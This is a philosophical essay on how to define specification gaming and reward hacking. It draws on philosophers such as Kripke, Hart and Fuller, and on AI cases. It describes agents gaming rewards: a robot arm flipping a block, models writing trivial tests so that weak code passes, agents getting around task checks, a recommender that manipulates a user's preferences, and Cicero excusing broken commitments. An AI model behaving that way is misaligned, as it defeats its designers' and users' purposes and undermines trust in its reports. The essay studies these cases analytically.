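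The choice of I, the information the designer is given, can reverse the verdict on Move 37, which looked like a blunder when AlphaGo played it. If DeepMind's team had seen only the board right after the move, they might well have said they didn't want it. If I includes what the move led to, they would have endorsed it, because they wanted AlphaGo to win. Judging the flipped block takes much less information. An engineer who sees the arm tip the block over while the grasping reward rises already knows she doesn't want this.

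So if *I* covers what the system did and what resulted, the definition classifies both cases correctly, even if nobody predicted either. It can also settle whether a brick may be stacked upside down, which the other approaches left open. The Lego team may never have thought about it, but they would probably have an answer if asked.

Whether a designer would endorse a behavior can depend on whether she judges the method as well as the result. For example, a simulated robot slid along the ground instead of walking, and a designer who judges only the result may have no reason to reject it.

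### Approval before and after the fact

*MONA* is mainly about a training method, and the method relies on a different judge from the definition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to take an early step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this incentive by training the agent on the reward for a single step,

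r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, so trivial code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with approval earned less measured reward but wrote much better code.

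Approval in advance would probably have ruled out Move 37, since no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method keeps agents from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand, as well as harmful ones. They therefore advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

The definition allows hindsight, so a move that the training method would have prevented may still not count as hacking. But no one can apply the definition until someone has the required understanding. An incomprehensible strategy may be a discovery or a bad strategy that earns reward by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell which it is, or even realize they need to ask.

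### Earlier uses of informed approval

Philosophers have long used conditionals of this kind. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements in terms of how an imagined, fully informed and impartial observer would react. Norlin (1995), in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, compares later theories of this type to the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. The theories treat goodness the same way, with "look good" in place of "look yellow".

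Most of the later theories concern well-being. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how they developed. The simplest theory is that whatever I desire is good for me, but this fails if I want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. The obvious fix is to ask what I would desire if I were fully informed about the drug. Philosophers then added that I must be able to understand the information, know from experience what each option is like, and be rational in choosing means to my ends.

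By that point, the imagined person is very different from the real one. An uneducated labourer who had learned mathematics and come to love difficult proofs might want to spend the day on a theorem, but this has little to do with what is good for him as he is. Peter Railton therefore made the imagined person an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning.

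*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to what an AI should do. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky's proposal for a very powerful AI goes much further. It says the AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists conditions that include knowing everything the AI knows, considering all the arguments and knowing ourselves perfectly.

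Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents are a more modest proposal. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". A formal version would have to define both the operator and the reflection. The table compares whose judgment counts in these proposals and in the definition of reward hacking.

| Proposal | Who judges | How the judge differs from the real person | What the judge assesses |
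|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking as Farquhar and colleagues define it | The system designer | Understands what happened | The way an agent got its reward |
| Railton's account of well-being | The person whose good is in question | Has full, vivid information and reasons without error | What to want in the person's actual situation |
| Extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky proposes it | Humankind | Knows more, thinks faster and has matured | What a very powerful AI should do |
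| Approval-direction, as Arbital describes it | The operator | Has reflected | One action |

### Whether a better-informed designer is still the designer

The more a theory changes a person to make them an informed judge, the harder it is to explain why the real person should accept that judge's verdict. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such accounts are unworkable, and Rosati raised two objections a year later.

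Norlin first argues that people may not care what their informed selves want. Her example is a person who bluntly points out her friends' faults. This person's informed self needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. If the person has no empathy herself, she may not care what her empathetic informed self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of herself craves it.

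Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. Someone can try both licorice and peach ice cream and remain the same person. But a person must already be of a certain sort to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would lack the settled personality needed to prefer one to the other.

Shemmer also argues that an informed self may want things for the actual self that don't serve her. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his desire reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would fix this, but being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

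Norlin replies to Rosati that her objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. She might accept a theory that requires no more than the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, similarly distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which require only accurate information and considered judgement. He argues that the criticisms undermine theories based on ideal preferences but not those based on informed ones, and that the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's further point that a person's ideals may conflict with her current motives. He counts the ideals among her motives.

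Limited information works well as a standard for specification gaming. To judge the flip, an engineer needs to know what happened to one brick, and she doesn't have to imagine other lives. Full information could produce the wrong verdict. Suppose every fact and argument together would convince her that teaching robots to stack bricks is a waste of time. She would then reject a perfect stack, and since the stack scores highly, it would count as gaming. The information has to tell her about the behaviour without changing her goal.

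Yudkowsky's notion of *distance* can express this limit. A volition is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if they would first need extended education and argument, and at a long distance if their present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky advises anyone helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree with. The same limit suits verdicts about gaming, and the flipped block is well within it.

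Even at a short distance, there may be no single answer to what the designer would endorse. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases where what a person would want is unpredictable, and *muddle* for cases where it is inconsistent, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. If the Lego team were asked about a brick stacked upside down, they might accept it on a day when they needed a success to report and reject it the next day. The definition can't classify such a case unless someone specifies which day's judgment counts.

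*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out a more basic difficulty, raised by the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why her informed desires should be preferred to her actual ones. Although Sobel had earlier attacked full-information theories, he replies that information lets her respond to what an option is really like. For example, in a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, she cleanses her palate between flavours, and the organisers don't need to know the right answer beforehand.

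The answer to Enoch's question depends on the robot arm's behaviour. The Lego team wanted a stack before training began, so their informed reaction to the flip reveals an intention they already had, and counterfactual endorsement is a good test of intent. Their reaction to an upside-down brick may instead create an intention. Endorsement then decides what the intent will be from now on, and a team that prefers not to admit to gaming can avoid doing so by endorsing the behaviour.

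### Endorsement that the system has shaped

A designer's attitudes can change between writing a specification and judging the result, and the system itself may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem mainly for people who use AI systems. In its model, a person's reward function R_θ depends on a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the person may score the same event differently before and after the change.

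In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first he never wants to see them, even if he would later come to believe them. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who always wants to see them. If Bob scores each exposure when it happens, the first gets −100 and each later one gets 100. Over three or more steps, showing him the theories every time earns the highest total. No policy is best under both his original and his changed reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

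If we judge the system by what Bob endorses at the last step, it has not gamed its specification, because it has done nothing he would reject. But the system itself produced that endorsement. Giving Bob more information would help if the system had only planted false beliefs, but another of the paper's examples involves no such deception. A user called Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead learns to soothe her worries about her health, and she ends up truly satisfied. Even if she knew exactly what the assistant did, she might still be glad of it.

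*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard when the preferences that set it are unstable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system facing this difficulty and find fault with all of them. Several of these are also possible choices of t.

Using the person's *final* attitudes gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. For Bob, manipulation is then the best policy even if the system acts only once. Using the *initial* attitudes prevents a system from winning approval by changing the person, but it can lock in views the person would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start. Using the attitudes the person would have had *without the system* leaves out any improvement the system helped bring about. Carroll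 and colleagues classify extrapolated volition as a fourth option, a *privileged* set of attitudes that someone has picked out as correct. Picking that set requires a moral judgement.

Their own proposal avoids choosing between these attitudes. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, none of the people that someone might become would rather the system had done nothing. This excludes the manipulation of Bob, but Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes.

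They are asking what a system should optimise, however, and whether past behaviour counts as specification gaming is a narrower question. For that question, the best standard seems to be what the designer would endorse if she had the attitudes she held when she wrote the specification but knew what happened later. Lock-in is less worrying here, because she can say that the system did what she intended and still change the specification for next time. Move 37 passes this test because DeepMind's team wanted AlphaGo to win before the match began, even though the match may have changed many people's ideas about good Go.

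This choice assumes that one can add the later information without changing the earlier attitudes. That is easy to imagine for a Go result, but much harder for a system that someone has lived with for years, because she may need that experience to understand the system, and it may also have changed her.

### Three cases that test the definition

A designer may reject or welcome a behaviour for reasons that have nothing to do with gaming. Suppose a language model writes a program that passes all of its designer's tests but has an ordinary bug in a case that no test covers. The program scores highly and the designer would reject it if she knew about the bug, so it meets both conditions of the standard, even though the model made an honest mistake.

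One repair is to require that the rejected feature helped earn the score. The program is then not gaming, because correcting the slip would leave its score unchanged. The Lego arm's flip is still gaming, because the arm would have lost the grasping reward if it had left the brick upright on the table. The words "in a way" in the original definition may already imply this requirement. Without it, every high-scoring failure would count as gaming in hindsight.

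The repair works only if someone can describe the same behaviour without the offending feature and work out what it would have scored. It also excludes some cases that the standard definition includes. The robot that earned reward only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom could leave the kitchen dirty and still earn full reward. Cleaning the kitchen would not have lowered its score, so leaving it dirty did not help to earn that score, and the repaired definition does not count it as gaming. If the reward also penalised time or effort, skipping the kitchen would raise the score and would count as gaming.

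Unwelcome side effects raise a different problem. Suppose a robot arm stacks its bricks properly but scratches the table. A designer judging the behaviour as a whole might accept a faint scratch but not a ruined antique, so under the original definition, whether the arm is gaming would depend on the table's value. The first repair solves this if the scratching contributes nothing to the score. But if the arm meets its time limit only by dragging the bricks hard across the table, the scratching helps earn the score, and the repaired definition counts a proper stack as gaming.

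It works better to ask the designer only whether the arm did the task she set. She can answer that it did, and that it also damaged the table. The damage is a reason to add a penalty for scratches to the reward, but the arm still built the stack. However, this narrower question assumes that she can tell the task from its side effects, and that distinction was in doubt for the robot that slid instead of walking.

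A designer can also be glad that a system found a loophole. Suppose a researcher trains a robot arm in a new simulator, and it earns the reward for a brick's height by exploiting a physics error that shoots the brick into the air. She is delighted to have found the error before her colleagues relied on the simulator. If her delight counts as endorsement, the arm has not gamed its specification. Yet she will fix the error and retrain the arm, which suggests that she does not endorse the behavior itself.

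The designer is delighted to learn of the behaviour, but she doesn't accept it as a way of lifting bricks. We can separate the two attitudes by asking whether she would keep the specification now that she knows what it rewards. This test assumes that she is free to change the specification and has no unrelated reason to keep it, such as the cost of another training run.

An informed designer may still endorse some loopholes. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that produces a table of values as fast as possible, and the system finds the finished table in an old file and copies it. If she only needs the values, she will keep both the program and the specification, so the shortcut is not gaming. If she wanted a method she could use on new data, she will reject the shortcut. The program, its score and the facts she learns about it are the same in both cases, so her answer depends on what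 she wanted the program for.

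## The view that gaming is relative to an observer

Suppose the engineer who needs only a table of values shares her program with a colleague who needs a method for new data. If the system copies the old table, she gets what she needs, but he still has no method. Cases like this suggest that whether the system is gaming depends on who is judging, which could mean two things.

The *weak claim* is that "gaming" relates a behaviour b, a specification S and a reference standard R, which is whatever someone judges the behaviour by besides the specification. The relation G(b, S, R) holds if b does well by S and badly by R. "The arm gamed its reward" leaves out R, so it is incomplete, just as "the shop is on the left" is until the speaker says which way to face. Such statements are observer-relative, meaning they are true or false only once it is clear whose purposes or standards apply.

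The *strong claim* is that no fact makes one standard the right one. On this view, the Lego team's wish for a stack is no more valid as a standard than the wish of a passer-by who enjoys watching bricks turn over.

The weak claim is hard to deny, because each definition in the previous sections requires someone to choose R, whether R is a true reward, a base policy or an informed designer.

### A loophole that counts as a success

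Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives on loopholes. People who develop learning algorithms set an objective, often scoring points in an Atari video game, to test whether an algorithm can reach it. It doesn't matter to them whether the agent gets its points through a loophole. Gaming is even "a good sign", because the agent has found a new way to do what it was told. But the same ingenuity is a problem for people who want the agent to stack blocks.

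Krakovna and colleagues call the behaviour specification gaming from both perspectives, so the two groups agree that gaming happened and disagree only about whether it matters. One could also argue that the tester's intended outcome is just a high score, in which case the flip achieved it and was not gaming from the tester's perspective. This argument is consistent with their definition, which does not specify whose intention counts.

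Testers also want to know different things. A tester who watches a boat circle in a lagoon learns a lot about the algorithm's ability to raise a score but very little about its ability to race, which is what OpenAI's benchmark was meant to measure.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar split in the dungeon game NetHack. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but agents manage this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. This result suits someone who wants points but not someone who wants a program that can finish the game.

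Cicero is a less obvious case. Meta AI built it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then reveal their troop movements simultaneously. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, recalls that its messages had to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about them. When it planned to attack an ally, it drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected them as strategically harmful, so Cicero sent nothing. After a move that annoyed an ally it still needed, Cicero quite often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it.

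Dharna and colleagues discuss Cicero among their examples of superhuman play, not in their chapter on reward hacking. That fits Zijlstra's explanation that the rule exists because players who lie often lose the trust of others. Silence works well for keeping that trust, but someone who wanted the rule to make Cicero an honest partner would see the silence and the excuse as a way around it.

### When developers and users want different things

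A language model usually has specifications from more than one person. A developer writes the reward function for training, and later a user writes a prompt. People use the term "reward hacking" in both settings, but one recent terminology separates them. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* occurs when a model in training earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. *Task gaming* occurs when a model cheats on a task given to it in words, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The standard is the developer's intent in the first case and the user's intent in the second.

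Exploiting a faulty reward and cheating on a user's task can each occur without the other. A model trained on people's ratings may exploit flaws in that reward by learning to flatter the raters, or to use a word like "genuinely" far more than its developers wanted, without cheating on any task a user set. Training on documents about reward hacking can also lead a model to cheat on a user's task, even when no faulty reward taught it to. Some people suspect that even a faultless reward can teach a model persistence that later leads it to cheat, but this is speculation.

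A statement that a model "hacks its reward" can therefore be true by the developer's standard and false by the user's.

Users can also disagree about whether the same output is gaming. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, which treats the user's unstated intent as the true reward, gives the example of a request to "make it fast". Speed normally goes with good engineering, but an agent that pursues it hard enough may produce code that nobody can maintain. A user who has to keep the program running for ten years could fairly call this gaming, but the same code in response to the same prompt would satisfy a user who needs one result tonight and will then delete the program.

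The paper's data contain a harder case. They come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks. In all 2,386 attempts labelled as hacks in the cleaned data, the agent had a prompt telling it to hack. If the user's intent is the true reward, these agents did what the user intended when they got around the task's checks, so the label makes sense only by the standard of whoever set the underlying task.

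The paper classes another 2,376 attempts as refusals, in which agents given the same kind of prompt either solved the task legitimately or failed it. These agents did badly by the standard of the prompt's author.

### Exploits in video games

Video-game players have long argued about exploits, which are bugs or features that give players an advantage the game's makers did not plan. Most players and developers consider exploiting a form of cheating. Its defenders argue that the software allows the moves, that anyone who learns of them can use them, and that some take great skill to find or carry out. Opponents reply that exploits violate the spirit of the game even if no rule forbids them, and that they damage the game's community.

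Both sides can agree about what the makers intended and still disagree about whether that intent should decide what counts as gaming. The strong claim describes this kind of disagreement, in which people know the relevant facts but apply different standards.

Game developers sometimes accept ways of playing that they didn't intend. In the *Tribes* games, players discovered "skiing", a bug that let them move faster than intended, and the developers came to support it. Rocket jumping, now a standard technique, also began as an unforeseen use of a game's mechanics. But in *EverQuest II*, developers removed large sums of money that players had created with a duplication bug, because the money had caused rampant inflation.

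Skiing became proper play only once it was adopted. The developers had never planned it, so a player who called it an exploit on the day it was discovered was right by the standard of that day.

Most developers of online games also prohibit exploits in their terms of service. A player who accepts those terms has agreed to play by the developer's standard, and that agreement is a fact that favours this standard over the others. This counts against the strong claim, at least for such games.

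### What an artifact is for

Philosophers disagree about what determines the function of an artifact, such as a tool or a machine. This matters for gaming because a reward function is also an artifact, and calling it faulty means it fails to do what it is for.

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, holds that "all functions are observer relative". A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. We say its function is to pump because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God by thumping, we would say its function was to thump. Searle argues that a function is roughly a cause that serves a purpose, and that purposes come from the attitudes of people and other animals. He notes that many people disagree.

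The height reward in the Lego simulator encouraged both lifting the brick and flipping it. On Searle's account, lifting is the reward's purpose and flipping is a mistake only because the team wanted a stack.

But Searle's account doesn't imply the strong claim. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, yet anyone who denies that it is a twenty-dollar bill is wrong. The attitudes behind such facts are not themselves observer-relative, since a person can think the bill is money whatever others believe about her thoughts. Likewise, the Lego team wanted a stack whatever anyone watching the arm believed. So whether a behavior is gaming can depend on people's attitudes and still be a matter of fact.

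*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* objects that Searle's claim about tools such as screwdrivers seems "either false or trivial". Someone could fairly call the weak claim trivial too, because every word for success or failure needs a standard. The weak claim is still useful because, without it, two people could argue at length about a Terminal-Wrench attempt before noticing that one of them is thinking of the task's author and the other of the prompt's author.

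The best support for the strong claim is Dennett's *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990). Dennett uses the design stance, which interprets objects by asking what they would be good for. He describes the inventor as "just another user", whose claim to know what a device is for can be overruled. Old flat irons now make better bookends than irons, and a computer is an excellent word processor even if Turing and von Neumann would have rejected that use.

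If a robot does something ambiguous, Dennett suggests first asking what it ought to have meant from its users' point of view. If that doesn't settle the question, one can ask the designers. But their answer may be out of date, because the robot may have adapted to its surroundings in ways they didn't foresee.

Dennett also doubts that there is always a deeper fact in the designer's mind. He once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, signalled that the runner was out while shouting "safe". When people asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He chose the shout because he was better at speaking than at hand signals, but any spectator could have made the same judgement. Reading his brain might not have helped, since it might have contained both intentions.

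An object's purpose can also change when the object changes hands. In another philosophical example, a vending machine built to accept US quarters ends up in Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal. The machine would accept this coin in either country. Doing so would have been an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama if the new owner chose the machine to accept the local coin.

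The case for the strong claim is that what a specification is for depends on people's attitudes, that several people may have attitudes towards it, and that even the designer may not have a definite answer. Someone might prefer the designer's standard because it helps engineers find faults, but that reason depends on a purpose other people need not share.

Someone could use these arguments to defend the strong claim about specification gaming, but none of these writers does so. Searle and Dennett were writing about functions and interpretation in general. Dennett also says that users decide what an artifact is for, which favours one standard over the others, and he finds it wildly implausible that any reading of a "keep off the grass" sign is as good as another. Krakovna and colleagues come closest when they say there is no objective way to distinguish welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.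 But they are describing the lack of a method, and there could still be a fact about which are which that nobody knows how to establish.

### Relative without being arbitrary

Literary critics have had a similar debate about whether a text has one correct interpretation or can mean anything. Hobbs, in *Against Confusion*, approaches the question from artificial intelligence and proposes treating interpretation as a function of two arguments, "the text and a set of beliefs". On this view, a critic should present both the interpretation and the beliefs that support it. A text may then have many interpretations without every interpretation fitting every set of beliefs.

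The same is true of gaming. If the standard R is a finished stack, the flipped block fails it no matter who checks. The passer-by can choose a different standard, but the flip would still fail R.

This shows that verdicts are not arbitrary once someone has chosen a standard, but the choice of standard could still be arbitrary. The best reason to think otherwise is that a specification is somebody's attempt to get something done. Without that attempt, the Lego reward is just a formula relating numbers to positions, and it has no loopholes. Calling something a loophole already refers to the purpose of the person who wrote the specification or adopted it for a task. The passer-by has a preference about the bricks but has not specified anything.

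Dennett's method of asking what a thing would be good for can't replace the designer's purpose in deciding what counts as gaming. His critics, drawing on psychology and archaeology, argue that designers' intentions are crucial to how people interpret artifacts, and this is particularly clear with gaming. Dennett concludes that the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek assembly of gears, was almost certainly a model of the planets' movements because it would have been a good one. By the same reasoning, the purpose of the CoastRunners score would be to produce circling in a lagoon, because it turned out to be good at that. Whatever a specification best produced would then be its purpose, so nothing would count as gaming.

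The table applies the rule that the standard comes from whoever wrote the specification or adopted it for the task.

| Behaviour | Specification | What its author wanted | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the block | The Lego team's reward | A stack | Yes |
| Move 37 | DeepMind's reward for winning | A win | No |
| Getting around the checks after a prompt to hack | The prompt | A way around the checks | No |
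| The same act | The task and its checks | A legitimate solution | Yes |
| Cicero's silence | The rule that messages match plans | The trust of other players, by Zijlstra's account | No |

The two verdicts on getting around the checks don't conflict, because they concern different specifications. Whose intent counts therefore depends on the specification being judged. The developer's intent is the standard for the reward function, and the user's is the standard for the prompt.

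The rule also explains why Go players could not make Move 37 gaming by judging it a mistake. They had firm views about good play, but they had not written AlphaGo's objective. According to Silver, the idea behind the move has since become part of Go knowledge. If the players' views had been the standard, the move would have gone from a violation to acceptable play without any change in what AlphaGo did or in DeepMind's goal, which was to win.

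The rule also covers new owners and testers. A factory that needs its bricks upside down could adopt the flipping arm, just as the owner in Panama adopted the vending machine. The arm would then satisfy the factory's specification, but it would still have gamed the Lego team's. Someone who adopts the faulty reward only to see whether an algorithm can raise it has set a different task, and flipping the brick succeeds at that task.

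The strong claim still seems correct in some cases. If the two engineers write one request together without noticing that they want different things from it, both are its authors, so authorship gives no reason to favour either of them. There can also be no fact about what a single designer wanted, as with Dennett the umpire. The Lego team may have been in this position about upside-down bricks.

The rule also does not settle whose interests matter. Suppose a company wants people to spend more time on its app, rewards the app for that time, and gets what it wants, but users lose sleep as a result. The app has not gamed its specification, though its users have good reason to object to what the company wanted.

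Experiments can show how often people actually disagree about what counts as gaming. How much of the strong claim holds in principle depends on whether a designer's purpose extends beyond the cases she had in mind. The same problem arises in philosophical work on following rules and in the interpretation of laws.

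## Whether a designer's intent covers cases nobody foresaw

Designers seldom foresee specification gaming, because someone who spots a loophole in time usually closes it. The Lego team thought the arm could earn the grasping reward only by grasping, so they presumably did not consider flipping the brick. Their general aim was for the arm to stack one brick on the other, but it is less clear how that aim could already exclude a behavior nobody had thought of.

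In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the thought of excluding dice must have occurred to this person when giving the order. Surely it need not have. Most people would accept the objection as true, but it is hard to explain what makes it true. The Lego team could make the same objection about the flip.

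### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's book an argument that nothing makes such claims true, and he published it in 1982. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises the puzzle. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where

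x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. She never considered 68 + 57, so she can't reply that she once told herself what the answer should be. She also can't say that she meant to go on in the same way, because the sceptic will ask which way that was. Kripke says, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect. He asks what fact about her past made it true that she meant plus, and how that fact could settle what she *ought* to say now.

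A sceptic could raise the same doubt about what the Lego team wanted. Perhaps they wanted a "quasi-stack", which is one brick on top of another until the agent discovers flipping, and a flipped brick after that. Every stack they had pictured before training was also a quasi-stack.

But this argument is too general to show that intent covers only the cases a designer foresaw. Suppose the team had foreseen the flip and written down that turning the brick over doesn't count. The sceptic could then ask what made "turning over" apply to this movement of the arm. If his argument works, an explicit exclusion is no better than an unstated one, and there is no fact about what an instruction literally means. Someone who accepts this has to give up the distinction between the letter of an instruction and its intent, and with it the idea of gaming an instruction.

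On the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, we can still say that a person means plus if her answers agree with her community's in enough cases. Wittgenstein himself writes that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that people show it in what they call following the rule or breaking it. On both accounts, what the team meant by "stack" depends on how people ordinarily use the word, and they don't ordinarily use it for a single brick lying upside down on a table.

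### What the designer would have said beforehand

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that the woman would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Philosophers call this a dispositional account because it explains what people mean in terms of how they are disposed to use their words. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who orders a pupil to keep adding 2 and later insists he knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should follow 1000. Wittgenstein takes this to mean roughly that the teacher would have answered "1002" if asked then, and Wittgenstein doesn't doubt that he would have. He compares it to a man's assumption that he would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water.

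On this account, a designer's intent excludes an unforeseen behaviour if she would have rejected it had someone described it to her before training. The test uses her attitudes from before the system acted, unlike endorsement after the fact. The Lego team, for example, would very probably have said that a flipped brick was no use to them.

Kripke raised three objections to dispositional accounts. The first is that a person's dispositions don't cover every case. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished adding them, yet plus is still defined for them. Likewise, a designer may be unable to take in a long or complicated strategy, in which case there is nothing she would have said about it. The second objection is that people make systematic mistakes. If the woman regularly forgets to carry a digit, she is disposed to give wrong answers, and the account seems to make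 them the right answers for whatever function she means. The third is that what she means is supposed to determine what she *should* say, while her dispositions determine only what she *would* say.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows why the objection about mistakes matters. The program's designers might well have rejected the move if someone had described it to them before the match. We can call that answer a mistake only because we already know what they wanted.

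According to *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language"*, Kripke's criticisms defeat a "strict" dispositional account but not a "loose" one. One could loosen the test for designers by letting them correct their answers once they know more. AlphaGo's designers would then accept Move 37, but it is hard to think of anything the Lego team could learn about the flip that would make them accept it as a stack. Kripke's sceptic would still ask which corrections are the right ones, but people who argue about gaming usually agree that words have meanings, so the looser test is often enough for them.

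### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers face a similar problem when a case arises that a rule's drafters didn't consider. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought judges had discretion in the penumbra and decided such cases much as a legislature would.

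Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there, so nobody needs to ask which purpose it is. But suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

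Another of Fuller's examples is closer to specification gaming. A law fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station, and it is evidently aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. One man dozes off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. A second man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law covers only the first man, though it was aimed at the second. Like the robot arm that flipped the block, the second man satisfies the literal rule but defeats its purpose.

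Schauer thinks Fuller chose good examples but misunderstood why they are good. The truck is a hard case only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Gaming likewise requires a specification to have a literal meaning independent of its purpose, because otherwise a behaviour could not satisfy the literal meaning and fail the purpose.

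Schauer's clearer examples include *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a man who killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. New York's statute made exceptions for things like fraud and duress, but not for murder. The majority and the dissent agreed that its plain words gave the killer the property, but disagreed about whether a court had to follow them. Judges can have good reasons to follow a law's words, such as people's need to know in advance what the law requires. Identifying gaming doesn't require a choice between words and purpose, because behaviour that games a specification satisfies its words by definition, which leaves only the purpose to consider.

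### A clear case and an unclear one

Fuller's point about the noisy car suggests a test for unforeseen cases. The designer's purpose covers such a case if every plausible account of that purpose leads to the same answer, but it may not if plausible accounts lead to different answers.

Suppose the arm had learned to flick the red brick into the air so that it landed on top of the blue one, finishing the stack without grasping anything. The Lego team first tried rewarding only finished stacks, which suggests that they cared only about the result. But their paper's title refers to "dexterous manipulation", which suggests that they wanted an arm that could handle objects with some skill. The table compares the two purposes.

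| Behaviour | If the purpose is a finished stack | If the purpose is an arm that can grasp and place things |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the red brick and setting it on the blue one | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Turning the red brick upside down on the table | Fails | Fails |
| Flicking the red brick onto the blue one | Succeeds | Fails |

Flipping the brick fails on both accounts, so the team did not need to foresee it to exclude it. But if asked about the flicked brick before training, the team might have given different answers depending on whether the question described a finished stack or a brick flying through the air. If so, they probably had no settled intention about it.

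The team could decide afterwards that flicking doesn't count, but that would draw a new boundary, and it would be misleading to present it as what they had meant all along. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about his concept of a game. He says that if someone drew a sharp boundary around it, he could not recognise that boundary as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all.

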